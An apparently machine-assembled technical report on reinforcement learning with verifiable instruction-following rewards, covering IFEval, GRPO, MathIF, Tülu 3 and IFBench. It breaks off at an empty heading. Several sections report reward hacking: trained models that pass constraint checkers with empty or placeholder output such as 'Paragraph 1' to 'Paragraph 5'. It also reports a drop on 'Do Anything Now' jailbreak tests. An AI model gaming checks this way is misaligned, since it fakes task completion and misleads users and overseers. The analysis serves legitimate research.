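# Adding verifiable instruction-following rewards to reinforcement learning on reasoning models

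## Checkable instructions, reasoning training and the loss to be repaired

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each output and using the result as the reward. Its best-known use, called Math-RLVR here, is on math problems, where the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Developers use Math-RLVR to make reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. These models often do badly at following simple instructions about the form of an answer, such as a word limit or a required format, and some do worse than the models they were trained from.

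A program can check a word limit about as easily as it can check a sum, so one remedy is to also reward the model for keeping to the limit. Researchers have worked on this approach, called IF-RLVR ("IF" for instruction following), since 2024. It may not remove the conflict between reasoning and obedience, since performance may drop elsewhere instead. The model may also learn to pass the checks without learning to do what the user asked.

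### Requests, constraints and checkers

A prompt with a checkable instruction contains a request, which is the task the user sets, and a constraint, which is a condition on the response. In one example, the request is to say who built the first artificial ice rink, and the constraint is that the answer should use fewer than 487 words.

That prompt comes from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a model acting as judge can be wrong, so IFEval includes only constraints that a short deterministic program, called a constraint checker, can verify. These are called hard constraints. A soft constraint, such as "Write with a funny tone", needs a person or another model to judge it.

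The word-count checker counts the words in the response and compares the total with the limit, so 486 words pass and 487 fail. The keyword checker passes a response if it contains every word on a required list. Neither checks whether the response answers the request. The sample answer about the ice rink gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 and passes its word-count check, but an answer that named the wrong man would pass too. This allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent.

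IFEval has 25 constraint types, including letter frequency, number of paragraphs, JSON output, all-lowercase text, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues appended one to three of them to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

Scoring can be strict or loose. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. If a user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the string match. Loose scoring therefore runs the checker on eight versions of the response: the original, plus every combination of three edits (strip the asterisks, drop the first line, drop the last line). If any version passes, the response passes. This allows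 correct answers that open with "Sure, here it is:" to pass, but it also passes some real failures, such as a response that exceeds its word limit until the program cuts its first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

IFEval accuracy can also be measured at the instruction level, as the share of individual constraints met, or at the prompt level, as the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level under strict scoring, and 85.37% and 79.30% under loose scoring. Papers differ in which of these four measures they report, so their "IFEval scores" are often not comparable.

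### From a check to a reward

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. It simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits a response for beating the prediction. GRPO has no critic and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. One round of training goes like this:

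1. The training program samples a group of G responses, or rollouts, to one prompt from the current model.
2. A checker gives each rollout a reward. In the math version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which states how far the rollout lies above or below the average of its group.
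4. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable.

The advantage of rollout i is its reward r minus the group mean μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

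where ρ is the probability of the rollout under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. (Implementations usually compute this ratio token by token.) The clipping limits the size of a step. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding any further rise in the probability of a good rollout once that probability has grown by 20%. The last term is the KL penalty, which holds the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself, with β setting how tightly.

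The documentation page *IFEval* includes a prompt with three constraints, with checkers for commas, highlighted sections and word count. Suppose four rollouts on such a prompt meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the constraints. A designer could use a fractional reward, equal to the share of constraints met, or an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a response meets all three and 0 otherwise.

| Constraints met | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
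|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional rewards have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the best rollout gets 0.33 divided by 0.24, or about +1.41. The all-or-nothing rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives the perfect rollout +1.73. Fractional rewards push down only the worst rollout, and the middling ones have no effect, whereas all-or-nothing rewards push down a rollout that missed one constraint as much as one that missed two.

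If all four rollouts meet the same number of constraints, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The group then provides no training signal about the constraints, whether the rollouts met all of them or none. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore kept only samples with nonzero advantage, collecting them until it had a full batch. All-or-nothing rewards produce groups with all-zero advantages more often than fractional rewards do. For example, rollouts that meet 2, 2, 1 and 0 of three constraints all earn zero under all-or-nothing rewards, while fractional rewards would still rank them.

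Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the gaps between scores, so rollouts that meet 10, 9, 9 and 8 of ten constraints get the same advantages as the 3, 2, 2 and 1 above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every rollout fails. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65, while four successes get +1 each.

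### The MathIF benchmark

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that reasoning training harms instruction following. It appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 under the byline Fu, Li and colleagues (2026). The paper introduces MathIF, a benchmark that attaches constraints to math problems. Earlier benchmarks used general prompts, and a math-trained model might do badly on those simply because they lie outside its domain.

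MathIF has 15 constraint types, nearly all familiar from IFEval, in four categories: length, lexical (language and keywords), format, and affix (how the response begins or ends). Fu and colleagues combined them into 30 compatible pairs and 15 triples, then added single constraints, pairs and triples to math problems ranging from primary-school exercises (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025). This gave 420 prompts, 140 each with one, two and three constraints. Hard accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, and soft accuracy is the average share of constraints met. A program checks every constraint, so "hard" and "soft" here describe the scoring rather than the type of constraint. A separate score records whether the final answer to the math problem is right.

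Fu and colleagues ran 23 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71%, and the worst, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, reached 7.62%. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen3-4B reached 44.05%, while a DeepSeek-R1 distillation with 70 billion parameters reached 41.43%. Models violated more constraints on harder problems. Qwen3-14B met all constraints on 71.11% of the GSM8K prompts but on only 20.00% of the AIME prompts. Hard accuracy also mostly fell as the number of constraints rose, though less uniformly than Fu and colleagues claim. In their breakdown, Qwen3-14B did better with three constraints (47.86%) than with two (40.71%).

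The constraints also lowered most models' math accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the problems without constraints and 64.29% with them, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. Two models improved slightly.

This evidence does not yet show that reasoning training makes models worse at following instructions. If anything, those of the 23 models that solve the most problems also tend to meet the most constraints. The larger Qwen3 models rank near the top on both measures, and the small math specialists rank near the bottom. But the models differ in size, maker, data and training method, so ranking them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark from Together AI and Stanford University, applies constraints to the reasoning trace itself. Fewer than 25% of traces complied for even the best open model it tested, but this result cannot isolate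 the effect of reasoning training either, because it does not compare models before and after that training.

### Which comparisons isolate reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues tested three large models on IFEval before and after reasoning training, using strict prompt-level scoring. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.38%, and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation trained from it scored 78.74%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 80.96% to 58.04% when trained into s1-32B, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fell from 80.03% to 57.11% when trained into OlympicCoder-32B. These are the largest losses in the paper. But all three reasoning models were produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, here long reasoning traces. This is called distillation when the traces come from a stronger model. No reinforcement learning took place between the two scores, so the losses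 are not direct evidence about RLVR.

Fu and colleagues trained smaller models themselves, starting from four Qwen2.5 models and drawing on about 40,000 math problems. One arm used fine-tuning on 18,000 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, another used the same fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and a third went straight to GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They call the third arm cold-start RL, and it is Math-RLVR with no other training mixed in.

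| Starting model | Hard accuracy, before → after | Soft accuracy, before → after | Math average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 → 9.52 | 27.26 → 23.97 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 → 10.48 | 33.13 → 27.26 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 → 8.33 | 23.33 → 21.31 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 → 7.85 | 23.53 → 22.62 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

Every constraint score fell and every math score rose, but the changes are mostly small. With 420 prompts and a pass rate near 10%, the standard error of one hard-accuracy score is about 1.5 points, and three of the four drops are below 2 points. In the smallest drop, the model met all constraints on two fewer prompts. Only the drop of about 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B looks clearly larger than noise.

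The arm with both steps also shows the effect of reinforcement learning, since each fine-tuned model can be compared before and after GRPO. Hard accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 7.86%, and the other three models moved by less than a percentage point, one of them upwards. Fine-tuning had already done the damage, most visibly on Qwen2.5-7B, where hard accuracy fell from 15.95% to 7.86%.

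These small numbers are weak evidence that Math-RLVR does little harm to instruction following, for two reasons. The starting models met all constraints on at most 16% of prompts, so they had little instruction-following ability to lose, unlike an instruction-tuned model that begins above 80% on IFEval. The runs were also short, with one pass over the data and responses capped at 3,072 tokens, while serious reasoning models write much longer traces.

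The length of the trace seems to matter. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and changed only the cap on rollout length, giving no reward to rollouts that exceeded it. The model began with a hard accuracy of 17.14% and a math average of 36.13. A cap of about 1,000 tokens raised hard accuracy to 19.05% and cut math to 28.73, while a cap of about 8,000 lowered hard accuracy to 14.29% and raised math to 39.82. The trend is not perfectly steady across the caps in between (math peaked at 40.03 with a cap of 4,000), but the results at the shortest and longest caps suggest a trade-off between hard accuracy and math. This comparison does isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though on a model that had already been distilled.

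They also lengthened the same model's traces without any training, by appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning. They did this between two and eight times, and soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily. Because the problems stay the same, this is better evidence than their other finding on length, that a model's longer traces go with more violations. Hard problems produce both long traces and more violations.

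Fu and colleagues suspect that the loss occurs because longer traces put the constraint further from the final answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its math correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

### An explanation from attention

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, came to a similar suspicion from a different experiment. They had existing models answer IFEval prompts twice, once directly and once after an instruction to reason step by step. Each model's weights were the same in both runs, so the experiment isolates the effect of reasoning and does not test any training method. On loose instruction-level scoring, 13 of 14 models did worse when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The exception,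 Mixtral-8x7B, improved. On ComplexBench, which has nested and conditional constraints, all the models did worse when they reasoned.

They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the same family. V3 scored 85.2% on IFEval and R1 scored 83.3%. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not fully controlled, because the reasoning model may have gone through several further stages of training.

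Li and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand and found that reasoning helped with structure (valid JSON, text in quotation marks) and with unusual lexical requirements, such as using the letter q six times. Reasoning hurt when the model planned its content at length and neglected a word limit, or when it added a translation to an answer that was supposed to be in one foreign language only.

To explain the losses they measured attention, the weights by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Their constraint attention is the average weight on the tokens of the prompt that state the constraint. For layer l and step t, with C the set of those tokens and a the attention averaged over the layer's heads,

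$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

They averaged this over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. The difference was usually positive, so the model attended less to the constraint after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning hurt than where it helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

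The average drop in attention is weak evidence alone. Attention weights sum to one, so a few hundred extra tokens of reasoning will reduce the weight on nearly everything before them, including constraints the model still obeys. The contrast between harmful and helpful cases is stronger evidence, but it is still a correlation, and Li and colleagues did not intervene on attention to see whether obedience returned. The repeated constraint in MathIF is the closest thing to an intervention, and it fits the account.

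Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well a model followed instructions, while Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well when their reasoning was longer. The first study used general writing tasks and the second used math problems, and part of the correlation in MathIF probably reflects problem difficulty. Difficulty does not confound the experiments with "Wait" and with rollout caps, but they used only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

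Some of the loss under step-by-step prompting can be recovered without retraining the model. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict for each prompt whether reasoning would help, and let the model reason only when the classifier predicted it would. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score recovered from 59.0% to 69.7%. This method is of little use for prompts that need both a long derivation and a strict format, where a change in training can help.

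### What would count as removing the trade-off

Suppose developers train two copies of the same model, one with only math rewards and the other with only constraint rewards. Each run produces a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that specialises in one ability. The trade-off is gone if a third checkpoint, produced from the same starting model with a comparable amount of training, matches the math specialist on math and the constraint specialist on constraint satisfaction, within benchmark noise. This test is this report's own and does not come from Fu, Li or their colleagues.

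This test is hard to pass. Repeating the constraint in Qwen3-32B's trace fails it because obedience rose by 15 points but correctness fell by 6. The 1,000-token cap also fails. Beating a math-trained model on IFEval is not enough to pass, because that model may have started from a very low score.

A checkpoint can also look as if it passes while the cost has gone somewhere that the two headline scores do not cover. There are four places to look:

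- Math accuracy. A small loss is easy to miss when a paper gives one average over several benchmarks, or only tests math without constraints in the prompt.
- Response quality, meaning a judge's rating of how well the response answers the request with the constraint left out. No constraint checker measures this.
- Unseen constraints. A model may master the 25 types in IFEval and little beyond them, which is why later work tests on IFBench, a set of 58 other types meant to be absent from training.
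- The ability to learn from later training. GRPO depends on differences between rollouts. If constraint training makes a model's responses to a prompt more alike, more groups will come out with equal rewards, and a later round of math training will have less to work with even though the checkpoint's scores looked fine when the round began.

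## Tülu 3: the IFEval checks become a training reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), in which the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and settings it used to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models. The resulting models solve math problems in a short series of steps and do not write long reasoning traces. Responses in the reinforcement learning stage were limited to 2,048 tokens.

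Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) and then RLVR. DPO teaches the model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. Because RLVR is the last stage, comparing the DPO model with the final model shows its effect.

### The prompts and the reward

To build the constraint prompts, Lambert and colleagues randomly sampled instructions from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, Tülu 2, and added constraints from IFEval's list of 25 types. They mixed the resulting 14,973 prompts with 7,473 problems from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The model was therefore rewarded for meeting constraints on half of the 29,946 prompts and for correct answers on the other half.

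Random pairing produces some strange prompts. One asks the model to measure the length of a pen in centimetres, which a chat model cannot do, and to use the letter e 14 times. The sample prompts in the paper have one constraint each, so there is no partial credit. A response earns 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a response that reaches the length limit without ending gets a penalty of 10.

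The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where v is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it stood when the stage began. The algorithm is PPO. Lambert and colleagues started its critic from a reward model, a network trained to score responses by general preference, which worked better on GSM8K than starting it from the DPO model. They also tried adding the reward model's own scores to the checker's reward. On GSM8K this did worse than the checker alone.

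Because PPO rescales the advantages, the reward of 10 matters mainly relative to β. The final 8-billion-parameter (8B) model used a β of 0.05, so a passing response loses its whole reward once its log-probability is 200 (10 divided by 0.05) higher than under the starting model. In a 300-token response, that is equivalent to making every token about twice as probable. With a β of 0.01, the break-even point rises to 1,000, equivalent to making every token about 28 times as probable, which allows text that the starting model would almost never write.

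### Scores before and after

The table gives scores for the DPO model and the final model at three sizes. Lambert and colleagues built the IFEval-OOD test from 52 constraint types outside IFEval's 25 and did not look at its scores during development. The IFBench scores come from later tests of the 8B models by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

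| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B (MATH rewards only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| IFEval-OOD | 23.9 → 24.3 | 26.4 → 27.8 | – |
| IFBench | 25.5 → 28.9 | – | – |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 → 34.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 49.8 → 51.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 → 68.2 | 83.3 → 83.1 | 86.6 → 87.0 |
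| TruthfulQA | 56.1 → 55.0 | 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |

The IFEval scores are almost certainly prompt-level loose accuracy. Lambert and colleagues label them that way in most places, but in one table they label the same numbers strict. *VerIF* (2025) reports 82.8% loose and 79.7% strict for a Tülu 3 model, which fits the loose label.

At 8B, the IFEval gain is 1.3 points, or seven of the 541 prompts. The standard error of a single score in this range is about 1.7 points. Both models answered the same prompts, so the error on the difference could be smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published scores. The IFBench gain is 3.4 points, or about ten of only 300 prompts, with a standard error of around 2.6 points on each score.

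The way Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B model also favours the IFEval result. They tried two DPO starting points and several values of β, scored a checkpoint every 100 training steps, and kept the one that did best on MATH and IFEval together. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winning score. They did not select on GSM8K, so its 3.3-point gain is better evidence that the stage worked. Some other 8B runs reached 84.8% on IFEval and 89.4% on GSM8K, but Lambert and colleagues rejected these models because they tended to do worse elsewhere.

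The 8B model's TruthfulQA score fell by 1.1 points and its safety average by 1.7. Most of the safety loss comes from one of the six tests, a set of 300 "Do Anything Now" prompts that try to persuade a model to drop its refusals. The score on that test fell from 69.7 to 62.0, while the scores on two of the other five improved slightly. Lambert and colleagues did not rerun the final 8B stage without the constraint prompts, so the cause could be the constraint rewards, the math rewards or general drift. A model that has learned to comply with arbitrary conditions might plausibly be easier to persuade, but they did not test this.

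### What the single-reward runs and larger models add

Before the final runs, Lambert and colleagues trained an experimental DPO checkpoint separately on GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts, using four values of β for each. In all three settings, the reward on the training prompts rose and some runs beat the starting model on the matching test, but the average over all benchmarks did not reliably rise with the reward. They published these results as curves without a table of scores, so readers cannot use the runs to compare the mixed model with models trained only on math or only on constraints.

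Pyatkin and colleagues later ran a much stronger version of the constraint-only experiment, starting from the 8B DPO model. The trained model reached 92.2 on IFEval, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 21.3. By comparison, the mixed stage in Tülu 3 seems to have changed the model only slightly, which may explain why it did little harm as much as the mixture of rewards does.

The 70B run changed the model even less, with a KL divergence from the starting model that stayed well below 1 throughout. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to a lower learning rate. When they tried a higher one, the divergence could rise sharply early on and lower the average score. The paper gives the β for this run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. The IFEval gain amounts to three more prompts passed, and the GSM8K score did not change, probably because the model already solved 93.5% of the problems.

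For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues dropped the constraint prompts, which had not helped much in early runs, and GSM8K, which the model had nearly saturated. They trained on MATH problems alone for 75 steps. IFEval still rose by a full point, nearly as much as it did for the 8B model, where half the training prompts had constraints. Both gains may be noise, so the 8B gain cannot be credited to the constraint rewards with any confidence.

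### Over-optimisation when the KL penalty is weak

Lambert and colleagues also read the outputs of constraint-trained models that had moved far from their starting point. With β at 0.01, they found that the model over-optimised against the checkers and "does not output meaningful content". This is reward hacking, and it occurred with only IFEval's own checks and a loose penalty.

They contrast these outputs with responses to the pen request from a run with β at 0.1. Most of these responses do address the request. Told to include the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the model gives a length of 15 to 20 centimetres and works both words into laboured sentences about materials and meaning. Told to write "craspedodromous" 25 times, it declines "for brevity". For the letter e, it gives a length and adds that the letter appears 14 times, when it appears 15 times.

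One of these supposedly healthy samples was required to have five paragraphs separated by a divider. It consists of the placeholders "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and never mentions a pen. Text like this can pass a checker that counts paragraphs. So a β ten times higher did not rule out empty answers, though a handful of samples is too few to tell how common they were.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that, in an idealised form of training against a fixed, imperfect checker, the KL penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the starting model rarely hacks and the permitted change is small. A stronger penalty also holds back the learning the designer wants, as the miscounted letters and the missing repetitions suggest.

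In the GSM8K runs, as β fell and the model moved further from its starting point, its average over all benchmarks usually dropped, although in one set of runs the model that had moved furthest had the highest average. A larger KL divergence did not reliably lead to a higher reward on math either.

### Training on the constraint types in the test

Lambert and colleagues screened their training prompts for overlap with the benchmarks, so the model did not train on IFEval's test prompts. But it had already trained on IFEval's constraint types well before the RLVR stage. The fine-tuning data included 29,980 synthetic prompts written to cover all 25 types. The preference data for the 8B model included another 65,530 prompts with constraints from the same list, plus 19,890 derived from the synthetic set.

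An experiment on the first stage, fine-tuning, suggests that the resulting skill can be narrow. When Lambert and colleagues removed the synthetic data (the constraint prompts along with synthetic math and code), the 8B model's score on the familiar constraints in IFEval dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. Its score on the unfamiliar constraints in IFEval-OOD barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0.

DPO did better, raising IFEval-OOD to 23.9, but RLVR then added only 0.4 points at 8B. The larger gain on IFBench is somewhat inconsistent with this, since the two tests share some constraint types, such as mentioning a given number of people's names. Neither test is precise enough to show whether RLVR taught the 8B model anything about unseen constraints. Any effect was modest, and the final model still failed more than 70% of the prompts on each test.

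Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, also did much worse on unfamiliar constraints, scoring 80.6 on IFEval and 26.1 on IFEval-OOD. It scored lower than Tülu 3 on IFEval but higher on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models with high IFEval scores are probably overfitting to the benchmark's set of constraints.

Training on the instruction types that IFEval tests is defensible if the aim is a product, because users ask for word limits and JSON and benefit from a model that handles those requests reliably. But such a model's IFEval score reflects practice on those 25 types, so it is poor evidence of a general ability to follow instructions.

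### A model with no reasoning loss to repair

The 8B model entered the RLVR stage with an IFEval score of 81.1, slightly above Meta's own chat model of the same size. No earlier reasoning training had damaged its instruction following, so there was no loss to reverse. RLVR changed the chat model only slightly and, at a low cost, produced a small gain on constraints and a clearer gain on math. This makes it reasonable to combine both kinds of reward in one training run, but it does not show that constraint rewards can undo the losses that Fu and colleagues measured in reasoning models.

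The 405B run is closer to that problem because it used Math-RLVR with no constraint rewards. The model's instruction following did not suffer, but its responses were capped at 1,024 tokens, and Fu and colleagues found the drop at a much longer cap.

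## IF-RLVR: many constraints per prompt and tests on unseen ones

In Tülu 3, the mixed training stage changed the model too little to show how much constraint rewards could improve it. It also left open whether the model had learned anything beyond the constraint types it had practised. In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues, including several of the Tülu 3 researchers, returned to both questions. They trained models on constraint rewards alone, attached up to six constraints to each prompt, and tested the models on IFBench, a new benchmark whose constraint types they meant to keep out of training. They presented the work at NeurIPS later that year.

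### Building IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues asked people who use language models which constraints they had tried, and wrote others by hand to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept the ones that a Python function could easily check, which left 58 types in seven groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
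| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | Mention at least N different people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence exactly N words longer than the last |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Pyatkin and colleagues used only prompts missing from its public release, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. Annotators then checked that each constraint made sense with its request, since a constraint about code, for example, does not suit a request for a summary. Each item in the custom group is instead a complete task with no separate request. The benchmark has 300 prompts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 256 with one constraint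 and 44 with two.

The annotators also tried to remove prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. Some conflicts remain by design. Two of the three copy constraints forbid the model from answering the request, so a model that answers it fails the check.

IFBench has strict and loose scoring, as IFEval does. According to the documentation from Ai2, the short name of the Allen Institute for AI, the published scores are mostly prompt-level loose accuracy, and for reasoning models the program removes the reasoning trace before it runs the checkers. With 300 prompts and scores near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 2.9 points. (The name can mislead, because *VerIF* uses an unrelated benchmark, also called IFBench, that tests methods of verification.)

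In a multi-turn version, the user makes a request, the assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint.

When IFBench came out, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although leading models did well on IFEval. Scores have since risen a lot. In May 2026, Ai2 reported results from the testing organisation Artificial Analysis in which xAI's Grok 4.20 came first with 82.9% and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. In a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%. But the constraint types and their checkers are public, so developers can train on them, which makes a high score in 2026 weaker evidence about unseen constraints than the same score in 2025.

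Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on code and tool use. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index but did fairly badly on IFBench.

### How far the training constraints differ from the test

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types, called IFTrain, and added the 25 types from IFEval. They state that none of the IFTrain types overlap with the test constraints, but the two published lists are more similar than this suggests.

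| IFTrain (training) | IFBench (test) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in sentence n, as word m | Put a keyword in sentence n, as word m |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Use no word twice | Use no word more than N times |
| Include one keyword once and another twice | Include four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
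| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

The two constraints in the first pair are the same, and those in the other pairs are closely related. Most IFBench types have no counterpart in IFTrain, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, or sorting European capitals by latitude. IFBench therefore mixes constraints that are new to the model with variations on ones it was trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues do not publish scores for individual types, so we can't tell how much of a gain comes from each kind.

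The same problem affects IFEval when a model trains on IFTrain alone. Several IFTrain constraints, such as including a keyword, using a letter a set number of times and separating paragraphs with a divider, closely resemble constraints in IFEval.

### The training data and the reward

Each training prompt starts as a request drawn at random from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. A program then adds between one and n constraints, using a list of conflicts to avoid combinations such as two incompatible lengths. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. Ai2 released a set with up to five constraints per prompt. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reports that this set has 95,373 prompts, of which about 24% have one constraint, 25% two, 24% three, 19% four and 7% five.

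The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where v is the checker's result for constraint i, and m and w are a multiplier and a weight that the designer can set to make some constraints count for more. If both are 1 and each check returns 1 or 0, the reward is the number of constraints met, and a response that meets three of five earns 3. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so this sum produces the same advantages as the fractional reward, which would give that response 0.6.

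When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Putting more constraints in each prompt makes this less likely. Suppose a model passes each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, and each prompt gets 16 rollouts. With one constraint, all 16 rollouts pass on about 18.5% of prompts. With five, all 16 earn the same total reward on only about 0.02% of prompts. Real constraints are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but the model still gets a useful signal from more of its training prompts.

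Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues find in *MDP-GRPO* that GRPO still becomes unstable with several constraints per prompt because the rewards within a group are so often tied or nearly tied. One of their remedies is to sample rollouts at several temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), which spreads the rewards out.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B model from the end of its DPO stage. They also trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2, and the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The standard settings were 16 rollouts per prompt, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

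### More constraints per prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Tülu did better when trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints than on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

The pattern is less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B. A third-party summary of Pyatkin and colleagues' results gives an IFBench score of 48.9 with one constraint, 53.1 with two, 59.5 with three, 55.8 with five and 54.1 with six. IFEval rose from 71.2 with one constraint to 85.8 with six, with a small dip at three. The IFBench gain of nearly 11 points between one and three constraints is probably real, but the later decline may not be, since differences of four or five points are not much larger than the noise on 300 prompts. These results support training on several constraints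 at once, but they aren't enough to determine the best number.

### Unseen types, values and categories

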